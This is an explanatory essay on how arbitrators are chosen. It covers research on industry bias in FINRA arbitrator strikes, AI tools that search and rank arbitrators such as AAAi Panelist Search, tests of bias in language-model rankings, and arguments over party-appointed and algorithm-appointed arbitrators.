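Brokerage firms use FINRA's forum repeatedly, while most investors use it once. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025) measures what difference this makes, using about 5,000 disputes between investors and financial advisers from 1998 to 2019. Investors claimed $240,000 in the median case and about $760,000 on average. The average award was 53% of the amount claimed.

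The researchers first estimated which way each arbitrator leaned, using a regression in which the share of the claim awarded depends on the features of the case, the place, the year and the identity of the arbitrator. The case features included the allegations, the type of investment, the size of the claim and the adviser's disciplinary record. An arbitrator's leaning is the part of the award that the regression attributes to the arbitrator after accounting for the other factors. Comparing average awards would not be enough, because one arbitrator may have heard stronger claims than another.

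This measure is relative. An "industry-friendly" arbitrator gives investors less than colleagues would in similar cases, which might be too little or exactly right.

Case features explained 19% of the variation in awards, and adding the arbitrators' identities raised this to 55%. Much of that increase is an artefact, because a regression with so many arbitrators also fits noise. When the researchers assigned arbitrators to cases at random, the figure still reached 37%. A policy brief by Seru, in *Tipping the scales*, presents the 36-point increase without this caveat. The differences between arbitrators remain large after a correction for noise. An arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awards 14 percentage points less of the claim, or $33,600 less in the median case.

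For 536 cases, the researchers also had the complete lists that FINRA's software had drawn. Arbitrators who gave below-average awards were about 50% more likely to be chosen than those who gave above-average ones. If both sides were equally good at striking, a leaning towards either side would not help an arbitrator get appointed. Everyone on a list was a candidate for the same case, so it is hard to attribute the difference to the strength of the claim.

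The 50% figure comes from a sample limited to arbitrators who had at least five awards and had chaired a panel. Among all the listed arbitrators whose leanings the researchers could estimate, the effect was less than half as strong and only marginally significant. Among those with at least seven awards, it was stronger than in the five-award sample. One would expect this pattern if scores based on few awards are mostly noise, but the size of the bias is still less certain than its direction.

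Two other findings suggest that information is the cause. Investors whose lawyers belonged to the Public Investors Advocate Bar Association (PIABA), a specialist bar association for such cases, got arbitrators whose awards typically ran about eight points higher. Hiring an ordinary lawyer made no measurable difference. After FINRA limited each party's previously unlimited strikes to four per list in 2007, the advantage of industry-friendly arbitrators fell by more than half, as we would expect if firms had been using their strikes better than investors.

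Firms with more arbitration experience did not get significantly friendlier arbitrators than other firms, which fits this account less well. Perhaps less experienced firms hire lawyers who already know the roster. Seru reports that firms keep "strike lists" of arbitrators to avoid, but the evidence is anecdotal.

FINRA's panels can lean towards the industry even when the draw is fair. Ernst & Young, and later KPMG, found no fault in the random draw, but the software then applies both parties' strikes and rankings, and only one party knows the candidates.

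### Competition for appointments

Comparing arbitrators with one another cannot show whether the whole roster favors one side. If every arbitrator cut every award by ten points, none of them would stand out. Egan and colleagues built a mathematical model to estimate this shared bias, and the rest of their figures depend on the model's assumptions.

In the model, an arbitrator believes that a fair award would be some share b of the claim but may decide to award a different share, a. FINRA pays arbitrators only for the cases they hear, so the expected payoff is

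P(a) × (fee − θ × |a − b|)

where P(a) is the chance of being appointed and θ measures how much it bothers the arbitrator to depart from a fair award. Firms know every arbitrator's a and strike the most generous ones. Consumers know nothing about individual arbitrators and strike at random. A lower a therefore improves the chance of an appointment, and many arbitrators shade their awards downwards.

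If arbitrators cared only about money, each would try to be slightly friendlier to the industry than the rest, until all were as friendly as possible. The model's arbitrators also care about fairness, so they stop well short of that. If consumers were as well informed as firms, they would strike the least generous arbitrators, and the same competition would push arbitrators towards the middle. Older studies of union-employer disputes, where both sides know the arbitrators, did find that arbitrators were largely interchangeable.

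The researchers set the fee at $1,200 for a typical four-day case. They chose θ so that the model reproduced the roughly five-point rise in awards they had estimated after the 2007 reform. The resulting value implies that an arbitrator would cut an award by one percentage point of the claim for an extra $100. The researchers inferred this trade-off from how awards changed after one reform, and nobody has observed an arbitrator making it.

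With these values, investors would receive an average of 61% of their claims if neither side had a say in the appointment, compared with the actual 53%. On an average claim of about $750,000, the difference of eight percentage points is about $60,000. The 61% is what the model's arbitrators consider fair, which is not necessarily what the investors deserved.

About 60% of the difference, or 4.5 points, comes from firms' better use of their strikes on a given roster. The other 40%, or 3.5 points, comes from arbitrators' competition for work, which tilts the roster itself. These two parts are hard to separate. In a simulation where arbitrators had no interest in future appointments but firms could still strike, the average award rose by only about one point. This is probably because arbitrators who follow their own convictions differ more from one another, so firms gain more by striking the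 generous ones.

In the model, some well-meant reforms hurt consumers. Higher pay makes arbitrators less independent of the firm, because each appointment becomes more valuable and only the firm's strikes can be avoided by changing behaviour. Doubling the fee would lower the average award by six points, or about $45,000. Raising the number of strikes from four to six on a list of ten would also lower it by about six points, because the firm would use its extra strikes well and the consumer would not. If consumers were informed, both changes would bring awards closer to the middle.

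A longer list helps uninformed consumers because four strikes remove a smaller share of 15 names than of ten. Lengthening the list from ten to 15 names without adding strikes would raise the average award by 3.7 points. In 2017 FINRA lengthened its list of public arbitrators to 15 but also raised the number of strikes to six. In the model, the two changes together lower awards by 0.7 points.

Awards would vary more if arbitrators were appointed at random. Their standard deviation is 24% lower under the current system, and a cautious investor might accept a somewhat lower average award in return for less variation. Firms argue that a system friendlier to consumers would attract meritless claims. The researchers estimate that such a claim has an expected payoff of only $2,150 under the current system, before the cost of bringing it.

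FINRA's defenders point to the control that investors have. In Financial Planning's *Just how fair is FINRA arbitration?*, a report on an early version of the study, Steven Caruso said that FINRA gives clients "more input into the process than any other dispute resolution forum". Caruso chaired FINRA's arbitration committee but had also long represented investors, so this is not just an industry view. He thought the option of a panel without industry arbitrators, introduced in 2011, made a noticeable difference. An investor can use that option without knowing anything about individual candidates, whereas striking names from the public list helps only parties who know whom to strike.

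### Would the same analytics for both sides close the gap?

If every consumer used them, the average award would, according to the model, rise to about 60% of the claim, almost as much as under random appointment. The variance of awards would be 68% lower than the variance in arbitrators' own views of what is fair. On these figures, informed striking is better than a lottery for anyone who dislikes risk.

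FINRA publishes its awards, and the report that consumers receive on each candidate lists that person's past cases, so a consumer could in principle repeat the researchers' analysis. Hardly anyone will do that for a single dispute, but software could do it with little effort, and data companies already sell research on arbitrators.

Selling the analytics to anyone who wants them would probably not be enough. One well-informed investor can strike as skilfully as the firm, but must still choose from a roster whose members have learned to please firms. Arbitrators have a reason to change only when they expect many investors to know how they tend to rule. Each investor who pays for the information therefore also helps later investors who don't, so too few will pay. This is a good argument for having the institution send the same scores to both sides with every list.

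The scores would still rest on little data, since only 2,714 of the 4,992 arbitrators in the study had decided more than one of its cases. For the rest, a score would be little better than a guess, and an investor might waste strikes by relying on it. A firm may also know things that no published award reveals, such as how an arbitrator behaved in a hearing before the case settled. Equal access to the public record would therefore narrow the gap but not quite close it.

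Better information could also bring back the gaming that de Clippel and colleagues describe, because each side could predict the other's strikes. The risk is small when the parties disagree only about money, since honest striking is then an equilibrium. It is larger when they also want some of the same things, such as an arbitrator who knows refrigeration or works quickly. An institution that gave both sides the same scores would therefore have a stronger reason to try shortlisting. In 2014, de Clippel and colleagues found no agency using it.

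Arbitrators would notice the scores too. Once both sides strike whoever looks extreme, an arbitrator's safest way to keep getting work is to keep a score near the average. That protects investors from a roster that leans towards the industry, but it could also discourage arbitrators from awarding the full amount to someone who has proved the whole claim.

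## AI tools that search for, rank and recommend arbitrators

Ranking tools help a party find possible arbitrators. The user describes the case, and the software searches a database of candidates and ranks them by how well they seem to fit. Statistics on how an arbitrator tends to rule are useful only later, once the party has a name to look up.

### From a case description to a ranked list

Suppose a case manager needs candidates for the refrigeration dispute and types in "defective commercial refrigeration units, sale of goods, some documents in Portuguese". The software first removes people who fail a fixed requirement, such as those who charge too much, have no free time this year or have a conflict of interest.

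It then compares her description with the profiles of everyone else. An ordinary keyword search would miss an arbitrator whose résumé mentions only "cold storage". Newer tools get around this with embeddings. A language model converts each passage of a résumé into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software converts the case description in the same way and looks for the nearest passages. A common measure of nearness is

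similarity = (q · r) / (|q| × |r|)

where q is the list of numbers for the description and r the list for the passage. The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom line corrects for their size. The closest possible match scores 1. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the description is (0.8, 0.6) and the cold-storage passage is (0.6, 0.8), both of size 1, the similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A passage about divorce settlements at (−0.6, 0.8) would score 0.

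Some tools stop there and list candidates by similarity. Others combine several scores, and the order then depends on how much weight each one gets. In this invented example, three candidates have passed the filters:

| Candidate | Expertise | Portuguese | Availability | Total, weighted 80/10/10 | Total, weighted 60/20/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
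| C | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Candidate A ranks first if expertise counts for 80% of the total score and last if it counts for 60%. Both weightings look reasonable, and a party that sees only the final ranking cannot tell which one the institution used.

When searching for an arbitrator, an institution looks for people who suit the case and whom both sides could accept, while a party looks for someone likely to be receptive to its arguments.

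### Automated conflict checks

A conflict checker compares the names of the parties and their lawyers with records of each candidate's employers, clients and past cases. The National Law Review reports that the AI Arbitrator builds its conflict checklist from information about the parties. Jus Mundi's directory, Jus Connect, maps links among arbitrators, lawyers and expert witnesses. It could show that a candidate once sat on a panel with a lawyer who now represents one of the parties.

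The check covers only the names entered into it. If the Brazilian distributor belongs to a holding company with a different name and nobody enters that name, a candidate who advises the holding company will probably pass. The check is also likely to flag candidates wrongly, because arbitration is a small profession and many of the links that software can find are harmless.

The software does not relieve arbitrators of their own duty to disclose, because some ties, such as a family friendship with one side's chief engineer, will not appear in any database. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), which govern the AI Arbitrator, that duty continues throughout the case.

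### AAAi Panelist Search

Case managers at the American Arbitration Association (AAA-ICDR) use AAAi Panelist Search to compile lists of arbitrators and mediators. Linda Beyea, the association's vice president of innovation, explained the tool's design in the association's November 2024 staff interview, *How AAA Is Driving Innovation in Dispute Resolution with AI*. The software searches the sections of each résumé on professional experience and dispute resolution experience. It splits them into passages and uses an OpenAI model to turn each passage into an embedding of over 3,000 numbers. Case managers can then filter the matches by state, bar admission, pay and other criteria.

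Beyea's example was a dispute over a football stadium. A keyword search for "football stadium" finds a handful of résumés, while the new tool also finds people who have worked on sports arenas. The tool highlights the matching passages, so the case manager can see why a name came up.

The idea for the American Arbitration Association's AAAi Panelist Search came through the association's internal suggestion platform. Ten case managers tried a first version, and the developers added filters for location and type of case in response to their comments. After positive results from 40 case managers, the leadership approved a wider release. *AAA-ICDR Launches AAAi Panelist Search with AI Technology* (2024), the October press release for the internal beta version, dates the start of testing to March. A select group of case managers compared the tool's results with their own selections, and most of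 them were using it to build lists by the end of the summer.

Ashley Aguiar, who manages construction cases, said a job that used to take 30 to 45 minutes now took 10 to 15. Later in the interview, she said that a list of 15 names took "seconds". The first figure is more believable as a measure of the whole job, because case managers still have to read the résumés. Her colleague Cindy Rumney estimated that the system did about half the work.

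The claims about quality are harder to assess because they partly conflict. Rumney said in the press release that the tool's results closely matched the selections of experienced case managers. In the interview, Beyea said that it found people whom case managers would have missed and that it reduced bias. She explained that a case manager may add a familiar arbitrator out of habit, while the AI has no such familiarity.

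Both claims could be true. For example, 11 of the 15 names on a typical list might have matched, and the other four might have been good arbitrators whom the staff had overlooked. The important figure is therefore the amount of overlap, which neither document gives. They also leave out how many cases the test covered, who judged the results, and whether the parties ever appointed the people the tool had added. The evidence for reduced bias comes from the opinions of case managers who liked the tool.

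The association planned to give parties access in selected cases in December 2024, with a page for comparing up to three candidates. It is unclear whether that happened. At the end of 2025, Esnou still described the ICDR's résumé-scanning system as an internal tool.

The association lets another product, the AI Arbitrator, choose the human who signs its awards. Secondary accounts differ on who makes this choice, but under Rule 7, in the version in force since February 2026, the AI Arbitrator selects one person from the association's national roster. The rule does not provide for a list of candidates or for ranking by the parties. If a party objects on grounds such as bias or lack of diligence, the association will remove the arbitrator and the software will choose again.

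The rules do not specify how the software chooses an arbitrator. According to Dechert, the arbitrator must have special training in the system, so the software probably has far fewer people to choose from than the roster contains. In early December 2026 the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page showed 17 names, although the product by then covered commercial as well as construction disputes. With so few candidates, the parties might reasonably ask whether the software ranks them, takes them in turn or picks at random.

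### Tools for parties and their lawyers

Jus Mundi builds Jus Connect with software that extracts facts from published awards and court enforcement proceedings, and adds information from arbitral institutions. *Introducing Jus Connect 2.0* (2023), published on the company's own news site, Daily Jus, lists filters for type of case, industry, location, rules, treaty and gender. One of its examples is a search for an Arabic-speaking lawyer who lives in Qatar but is not Qatari. With filters like these, the user still decides which of the remaining candidates is best.

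Jus Mundi has since moved towards recommending people. On October 27, 2026, it announced a private beta of arbitrator search in Jus AI, its research assistant, according to a listing alongside Daily Jus' *Jus Mundi and Legora Announce First Agent to Agent Integration in Arbitration* (2026). Jus Mundi serves more than 700 arbitration teams, by its own count in Daily Jus. If many of them rely on one ranking, one odd choice of weights could affect many appointments, whereas the teams' own prejudices would differ.

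Arbitrator Intelligence, founded by the law professor Catherine Rogers, tried to record how arbitrators behave. Fragale and Grilli describe its questionnaire in *Arbitration and Ar-byte-ration*. The first part asked for basic facts that anyone with the award or the file could provide. The second part, meant for a lawyer who had taken part, asked how the arbitrator had run the case. Institutions sent the questionnaire at the end of each arbitration and received free access to the resulting reports. According to Arbitrator Intelligence's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the questionnaire took about 15 minutes and did not ask for the parties' names or the facts of the dispute.

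The reports gave some idea of how willing an arbitrator was to order document production, or how closely they engaged with the evidence. But the service closed in 2024 after reaching what Esnou calls a "financial and commercial ceiling", and nothing lasting has replaced it. One likely difficulty is that lawyers who filled in the form were doing unpaid work that helped whoever appointed the arbitrator next, who might well be an opponent.

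### Thin records and polished profiles

Tools that rely on past awards have little information to use. Most commercial awards are confidential. The ICC publishes some through Jus Mundi, but only with information that the parties have approved, as *Artificial Intelligence in the Selection of Arbitrators* explains. Other awards contain no reasons because the parties chose not to pay for a reasoned award. An award signed by three arbitrators may be a compromise, and because dissents are rare, an outsider often cannot tell which outcome each arbitrator favored.

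The awards that do become public are also unusual. A case reaches enforcement proceedings, one of Jus Connect's sources, only if the losing side fails to pay. Disputes between foreign investors and states leave a much fuller public record than commercial ones, so a tool will have more information about an arbitrator who hears investment disputes than about one who has decided forty warranty cases. The second arbitrator is probably the better choice for the refrigeration dispute.

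Accounts of these tools sometimes overstate the data the tools have. Feng and Shen (2025), in *Selecting arbitrators by AI*, write that the AAA uses AI to analyse arbitrators' past decisions and procedural efficiency. But when AAA staff explain how Panelist Search works, they mention only résumés and conventional filters.

Some of the qualities that lawyers value most leave little record. *Who Picks the Arbitrator — You Or The Algorithm?* (De Palo and Lespérance, 2026) describes a mock hearing on the subject staged by Jus Mundi and JAMS, a large American arbitration provider. Sarah Reynolds, a practising arbitrator, argued that data cannot capture temperament, courage in deliberations, or the ability to win the trust of a divided panel. An algorithm that ranks arbitrators only on what it can measure might place people with these qualities lower. This is a real weakness, but the usual alternative,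 telephoning a colleague who appeared before the arbitrator once, also provides weak evidence. The feedback that the ICDR collects after each case may be better evidence, but the published account of Panelist Search does not mention it.

Candidates can also tailor their résumés to the search tool. At the panel Esnou reports on, an audience member asked how arbitrators should draft their résumés so that the ICDR's tool finds their skills. The ICDR's representative replied that the software links related terms, such as "energy" and "oil and gas", and that the level of detail in a résumé matters more and more. This is harmless when it prompts an arbitrator to mention real experience with cold stores, but it also rewards people who list every industry they have had the slightest contact with. A chatbot can easily produce a résumé that matches likely searches. Case managers can catch crude padding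 in the résumés they read, but they are less likely to notice that the search has missed an arbitrator who described their experience modestly.

Arbitrators have little control over the profiles that others compile about them. Feng and Shen warn that large-scale data collection may bring in family details or inaccurate negative records, which could damage an arbitrator's career. If a profile blames an arbitrator for a two-year delay that the parties requested, the arbitrator may get less work and never find out why. An arbitrator who does not know about the error cannot use whatever rights data protection law provides.

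Feng and Shen also worry that an institution, or whoever designs or owns the software, could manipulate the results without the parties noticing. They want arbitration associations to audit and certify the algorithms, but they doubt how well this would work for systems that keep learning, because their behaviour may change after an audit. The problem seems manageable for a tool like Panelist Search, because an embedding model stays the same until someone replaces it, and the association could repeat the audit then.

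### When past appointments count as merit

The most serious defect of a ranking tool may be one that grows with use. Suppose a specialised field has had ten cases and arbitrator A decided six of them. A tool that treats past appointments as a sign of quality puts A first every time, and its users always appoint the first name. After ten more cases, A has decided 16 of 20, and A's share has risen from 60% to 80%. After n more cases it is

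(6 + n) / (10 + n)

which reaches 96% when n is 90. Nobody has learned anything about A's ability in the meantime. The tool counts appointments that it brought about as further evidence that A deserves them.

The effect is smaller if people sometimes ignore the ranking. If they appoint the first-ranked arbitrator in half of the cases and otherwise appoint A at the old rate of 60%, A gets about eight of the next ten cases and reaches 70%. If the tool instead drew names at random in proportion to past appointments, A's expected share would stay at 60%, but A would keep any part of the original lead that came from luck.

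Appointments take up time, which limits the loop in which past appointments lead to new ones. An arbitrator with 16 cases may be unable to take another, and the ICDR's system takes caseload into account. Feng and Shen suggest using caseload data to spread work more evenly across a roster. An institution could also reserve a few places on every list for qualified people with few appointments.

Panelist Search may contain a weak version of the loop. Its staff do not mention counting appointments, but the tool searches two sections of the résumé, including the one on dispute-resolution experience. An arbitrator with a hundred past cases has more to write there than a newcomer, and the software can find those cases.

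The tribunal at the mock hearing proposed that the people who supervise such tools should follow a published standard when they review the results, be free to add candidates from outside the list, explain in writing why they followed or departed from the ranking, and keep records adequate to defend the appointment if a party challenged it. Of these safeguards, the freedom to add candidates does the most to interrupt the loop, provided that people use it, and written explanations would help show whether they do. Robert Mahari of Stanford, who argued in favour of AI-assisted selection, accepted that anyone who claims a tool reduces the concentration of appointments should have to demonstrate it.

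### Tests of bias in ranking people

The closest experiments concern job applicants and academic authors. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' recommendations for otherwise identical men and women. The models rated the women as more qualified and were up to three times more likely to hire them, yet recommended paying them less. Some models offered women about 89 cents for each dollar offered to men.

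*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) tested models by adding a name to a résumé and comparing its score with that of the same résumé without one. The effects varied by model and by résumé. One Gemini model lowered an underqualified candidate's score for both male and female names, and for names suggesting any of three racial groups. A Claude model raised two well-qualified candidates' scores for names suggesting any of the three groups. A DeepSeek model raised the score of a human-resources résumé only when the name was a woman's. An institution could not correct for such results with one fixed adjustment. It would have to test its own model on arbitrators' résumés and repeat the test after every update.

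The academic studies are closer to the problem of eminence. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) asked three models to recommend papers and found that the share of men and women among the recommended authors nearly matched the real share, which is mostly men. The authors' race and country did not differ significantly from the real figures either. A tool that behaved like this would add no bias of its own, but it would still recommend mostly men.

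Researchers disagree about whether models favour people who are already famous. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) reviews large experiments in which models drawing up reference lists strongly preferred highly cited papers and prestigious journals. *Who Gets Recommended?* tested the hypothesis that models prefer highly cited papers and rejected it. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) cites a study in which language models favoured popular films less than traditional recommendation software did.

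These findings apply best when a party pastes ten résumés into a chatbot and asks whom to appoint, because the model then evaluates candidates from their résumés, much as in the hiring experiments. Panelist Search only measures how similar two passages are, so a name that does not appear in the passage cannot change the score. Bias could still enter through the content if, for example, men's résumés describe more large cases because men were given more of them. Fame is also a bigger problem with arbitrators than with ordinary job applicants, because a chatbot's training data may contain hundreds of mentions of a leading arbitrator and none of an equally good one.

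An institution could test its own tool fairly cheaply. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compares thirteen models by subtracting the percentage of women who get a positive answer from the percentage of men. The institution could rerun 1,000 old searches with a candidate's résumé written first as a man's and then as a woman's. If the man's version made the list 400 times and the woman's version 360 times, the gap would be four percentage points. To test for the effect of fame, the institution could use the design of *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, which keeps a paper's content the same and varies five signals of prestige. The equivalent signals for an arbitrator might be a famous law firm or a long list of past appointments.

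The results would need to be compared with how people choose arbitrators without the software. Fragale and Grilli cite research showing that international panels consist mainly of men from North America and Europe. *Artificial Intelligence in the Selection of Arbitrators* attributes this partly to clients and their lawyers, because regular users of arbitration appoint people they know and newcomers look for former judges and familiar names. None of these authors gives current percentages, so their accounts show the direction of the bias but provide no baseline for measuring a tool.

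The ICDR's goal is that at least 30% of the names it considers are diverse in gender, race or ethnicity. Panelist Search shows which candidates count towards the goal. Case managers are responsible for meeting it, as they were before the tool existed, but only where the candidates also meet the parties' requirements. On a list of 15, the goal requires at least five such names. If the parties paid no attention to these characteristics, those five would get about a third of the appointments. But parties who prefer names they recognise can strike all five, and then the more diverse list would not make appointments more diverse.

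Some lawyers would defend the parties' right to do so. At the mock hearing, Maria Lucia Echandia of the law firm Hogan Lovells argued that a preference for someone who knows a particular legal culture or industry can be an informed judgement, and that a tool designed to correct it may serve the institution's aims instead of the parties'. Her objection is strongest against software that leaves out people the parties would have wanted, and much weaker against software that adds unfamiliar names to a list, since the parties can still reject them.

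## Whether an algorithm may make the appointment

The tools described so far recommend arbitrators, but somebody else usually appoints them. In *Don't rage against the machine* (2020), Mel Andrew Schwing argues that an algorithm should make the appointment itself, with some input from the parties. Schwing says that arbitrators appointed by one party are not truly independent, and that leaving the choice to an institution does not solve the problem because the people who run institutions have their own interests and biases.

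### Paulsson's moral hazard

The first part of this argument comes from Jan Paulsson, a law professor and arbitration lawyer. In a 2010 lecture in Miami, he called the practice of each side naming its own arbitrator a "moral hazard", because it tempts arbitrators to favour whoever appointed them. He had already made much of the case in Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Are Unilateral Appointments Defensible?*

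Paulsson starts from the premise that arbitration is legitimate because both sides trust the arbitrators. A party has little reason to trust someone its opponent picked. Each side picks in order to win, so the parties' contest continues in the tribunal's deliberations. Neither should expect to gain from this, because the other side is doing the same and may be better at it. He concludes that the parties should choose every arbitrator jointly or leave the choice to a neutral body.

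*Reconceptualizing the Party-Appointed Arbitrator and the Meaning of Impartiality* (Rogers, 2023) gives an ugly example. The United States appointed a former federal judge as an arbitrator in *Loewen*, a claim by Canadian investors under the North American trade agreement, NAFTA. Before he accepted, government officials told him, "You know, judge, if we lose this case we could lose NAFTA." The United States won. We can't tell from such stories how common the problem is.

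Paulsson's argument also does not apply where there is only one arbitrator, as in the refrigeration dispute, because neither party can appoint that person alone. In such cases, the argument for software has to rest on distrust of the institution.

### What dissents show

Paulsson's main statistic comes from two studies of ICC cases, in which the losing party's appointee wrote more than 95% of the dissents. *A question of impartiality*, by Gáspár-Szilágyi and Létourneau-Tremblay, found a similar pattern in investment cases. The 117 dissents it studied were significantly linked to appointment by the losing party, but not to the arbitrator's nationality or gender, or to appointment by the investor rather than the state.

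However, honest arbitrators would produce the same pattern. Suppose the refrigeration case had a panel of three, and each party appointed someone whose sincere views suited its case. If the chair agreed with the manufacturer, the distributor's appointee would be the likely dissenter, because the manufacturer's appointee would dissent only if less receptive to the manufacturer than the chair was. The 95% figure therefore shows that parties can predict how arbitrators will vote, but not that anyone voted against their own judgement.

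Most tribunals also agree. Daily Jus' *Exploring Dissenting Opinions in Arbitral Awards* (2026) covers 93 awards by panels, almost all of which included an arbitrator nominated by each side. Only 26 were majority decisions, and 17 of those carried a dissent. In the other 67 awards, the loser's nominee apparently joined the decision. But the majority may make concessions to the loser's appointee to get a unanimous award, a worry that Schneider (2011), in *Forbidding unilateral appointments of arbitrators*, attributes to the law professor Hans Smit. The statistics would not show whether an arbitrator got the damages reduced this way.

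Dissents may also serve as advertising. Peinhardt and Miller (2026), in *Dissenting for career advancement*, followed 472 arbitrators in investment cases decided by 2022. First dissents by investors' appointees favoured the investor 70% of the time, and those by states' appointees favoured the state 76% of the time. After a first dissent, an arbitrator's later roles were more likely to be as an investor's appointee (by 11 percentage points) or a state's appointee (by 28 points), and less likely to be as president of the tribunal (by 17 points).

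That fits the theory that parties reward partisans, while a president has to be acceptable to both sides. But the statistical model predicts which role a person fills in a given case, so it shows that the mix of their work changed, not necessarily that they got more work. Peinhardt and Miller also caution that these are correlations.

An experiment provides better evidence for Paulsson's view. Arbitrators may favour the party that appointed them because parties pick people who already sympathise with them, or because being picked creates sympathy. Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, isolated the second effect by giving arbitration professionals a hypothetical case and randomly varying who they were told had appointed them. Those who believed that one party had appointed them ruled more favourably to that party on who should pay the costs. Earlier sympathies cannot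 explain this, because the appointments were random.

Rogers objects that answering a survey is unlike working on a case for two or three years, and that other pressures, such as sympathy for the weaker party, may offset the effect. Both points are fair. The experiment makes it likely that the bias exists, but cannot show how many real awards it changes.

### The defence of party appointment

In *The Death of the Two-Headed Nightingale*, the arbitrator Charles Brower and Charles Rosenberg defend letting each party appoint an arbitrator. They point out that states were already appointing their own arbitrators under the Jay Treaty of 1794. They think a losing party is more likely to accept an award from a tribunal it helped to create, and that an obviously biased arbitrator loses influence over the other two arbitrators.

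Their reply about dissents is weaker. They compare a dissent rate of 22% in investment cases with 62% in the United States Supreme Court, but that court selects hard cases, while arbitrators have to decide whatever the parties bring. Brower also has a personal stake in the argument, since he has written ten dissents, more than anyone else in Peinhardt and Miller's data.

Schneider, who was president of the Swiss Arbitration Association, doubted that parties need to trust every arbitrator. He thought that many of them, especially far from home, want "a friend (not an agent!)" on the tribunal. On a panel of three, a Brazilian arbitrator might explain to two European colleagues why a distributor would report faults by telephone and keep no written record. The distributor could still lose, but not because the tribunal misunderstood how it did business.

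Rogers argues that all arbitrators have biases and that a friendly, like-minded panel may settle on an answer too quickly. A party's appointee can act as a devil's advocate who makes the others consider the opposing case. If so, an algorithm that filled all three seats with the highest scorers on one scale could remove a useful source of disagreement. A designer could program the software to pick people with different backgrounds, but it would still have to predict who would speak up.

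### From institutions to an algorithm

Paulsson himself concedes much of the second premise, that institutions have interests of their own. In *Shall We Have an Adult Conversation About Legitimacy?* (2017), he limited his proposal to a default rule that the parties could change once a dispute had arisen. He also admitted that he always loses the argument when someone replies, "I don't trust the institution". He thinks special interests created some institutions and still dominate them, and he had earlier warned that an institution could skew its roster towards an in-group.

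Some survey evidence suggests distrust of appointments by institutions. Rogers cites a 2017 survey by the law firm Berwin Leighton Paisner in which only 7% of respondents had "a lot of confidence" in institutions to make good appointments. That was the highest of five ratings, so many of the other 93% may have had moderate confidence. In the same survey, 79% thought party appointments increased a party's confidence in the process.

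The third premise, that an algorithm avoids these problems, is the weakest. Software has no stake in fees or future appointments, but the institution still builds or buys it, sets the weights and decides who is on the roster. A party that distrusts the institution's officials has little reason to trust its software unless someone independent can check it. Automation moves the officials' discretion from individual cases into the design, where one bad decision affects every case.

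Schwing also expects software to choose on merit and increase diversity, but this is doubtful if the software learns from skewed appointment records. Arbitrators would no longer need to please the parties but would have a reason to do whatever raised their score. Managadze (2024), in *The Discussion About Party-Appointed Arbitrators*, is sympathetic to the proposal but says it would need a lot of discussion and testing.

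Simpler reforms might also reduce the moral hazard. The CPR Institute, an American organisation that administers arbitrations, lets parties choose arbitrators through a process meant to keep the arbitrators from learning which party preferred them. Arbitrators who do not know who appointed them cannot feel loyal to that party, although Managadze notes that they can often guess. The method does not stop parties from choosing people who already agree with them.

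A list can help with that, because both sides influence the choice. In a comment on Paulsson's post, Albert Jan van den Berg wrote that he had run list appointments at the Netherlands Arbitration Institute for about eight years, and estimated that the parties' preferences coincided in 70–80% of cases. Where one side knows the names much better, as brokerage firms do, choosing the arbitrator by software or by lot would remove its advantage in striking names.

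### The mock hearing

JAMS and Jus Mundi staged a mock hearing with a tribunal and counsel for each side. De Palo and Lespérance, who work for the two organisers, published an account of it in March 2026. JAMS supplies arbitrators and Jus Mundi is developing tools for choosing them, so both have a commercial interest in the question.

Robert Mahari, who spoke for AI-assisted selection, argued that a well-designed system could bring some discipline to a process that has long depended on informal networks, provided that outsiders could audit the system. Unlike Schwing, he did not ask for software to replace human decision-makers.

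Maria Lucia Echandia objected that arbitration rests on consent, and that parties consent to particular decision-makers by choosing them. The objection is strong if a clause promises the parties a say or a named official's judgement, but much weaker if the clause adopts rules that openly provide for software. Parties already give up the choice when they leave an appointment to an institution, and nobody thinks the resulting award lacks consent.

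Her worry about software that corrects for a lack of diversity becomes more serious when the software makes the appointment, because the parties can no longer strike the names it adds. An institution could instead pursue diversity when it recruits for the roster, and publish any adjustment it makes to the scores. The parties could then learn of the policy before agreeing to it, and choose another institution if they disliked it.

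Sarah Reynolds argues that data cannot capture qualities such as courage in deliberations. An official who has never met the candidate does not know about these qualities either, and a random draw ignores them. Her objection is therefore best understood as a reason to let the parties choose, and it applies equally to any appointment made without them.

Enrique Molina of the law firm White & Case asked who is responsible when a party challenges an appointment that an algorithm influenced. Feng and Shen also find it hard to divide responsibility among the designer, the operator and the institution. The institution could accept responsibility in its rules and name an official to handle complaints, but that official may be unable to explain the choice. Molina preferred larger rosters, published appointment statistics and rotation, none of which requires giving authority to an algorithm.

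The tribunal then asked whether AI should remain optional if it were proved to make appointments more neutral and diverse. The answer was that forcing it on parties whose clauses do not mention it might go beyond what they agreed to, and that the proof is still incomplete. De Palo and Lespérance favour pilot programmes with public reporting.

The tribunal concluded that the final authority to appoint must stay with a named human who can exercise independent judgement and really override the software. Its four safeguards would work as follows in the refrigeration case:

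- **A published standard of review.** The parties know in advance what the official must check, such as experience with sale-of-goods disputes.
- **Power to add candidates.** The official can appoint a refrigeration specialist whom the software missed.
- **Written reasons.** The official explains why she followed the ranking or departed from it.
- **An auditable record.** The institution keeps enough evidence to defend the appointment if the loser challenges it.

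These safeguards suit a tool that recommends candidates. If an official has compared the candidates, added some of her own and explained her choice, she has made the appointment with the software's help. But her power to override the ranking brings back the discretion that Schwing wanted to remove. She could use it to help a friend or a regular customer, so the institution needs to record and publish how often officials override the software and in whose favour.

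### Why a lottery is easier to accept

FINRA's random draw does not meet the tribunal's standard either, because nobody considers whether the arbitrators it selects are the best for the case. Yet hardly anyone objects to the draw itself, while an unexplained score that selected the same person would look suspicious.

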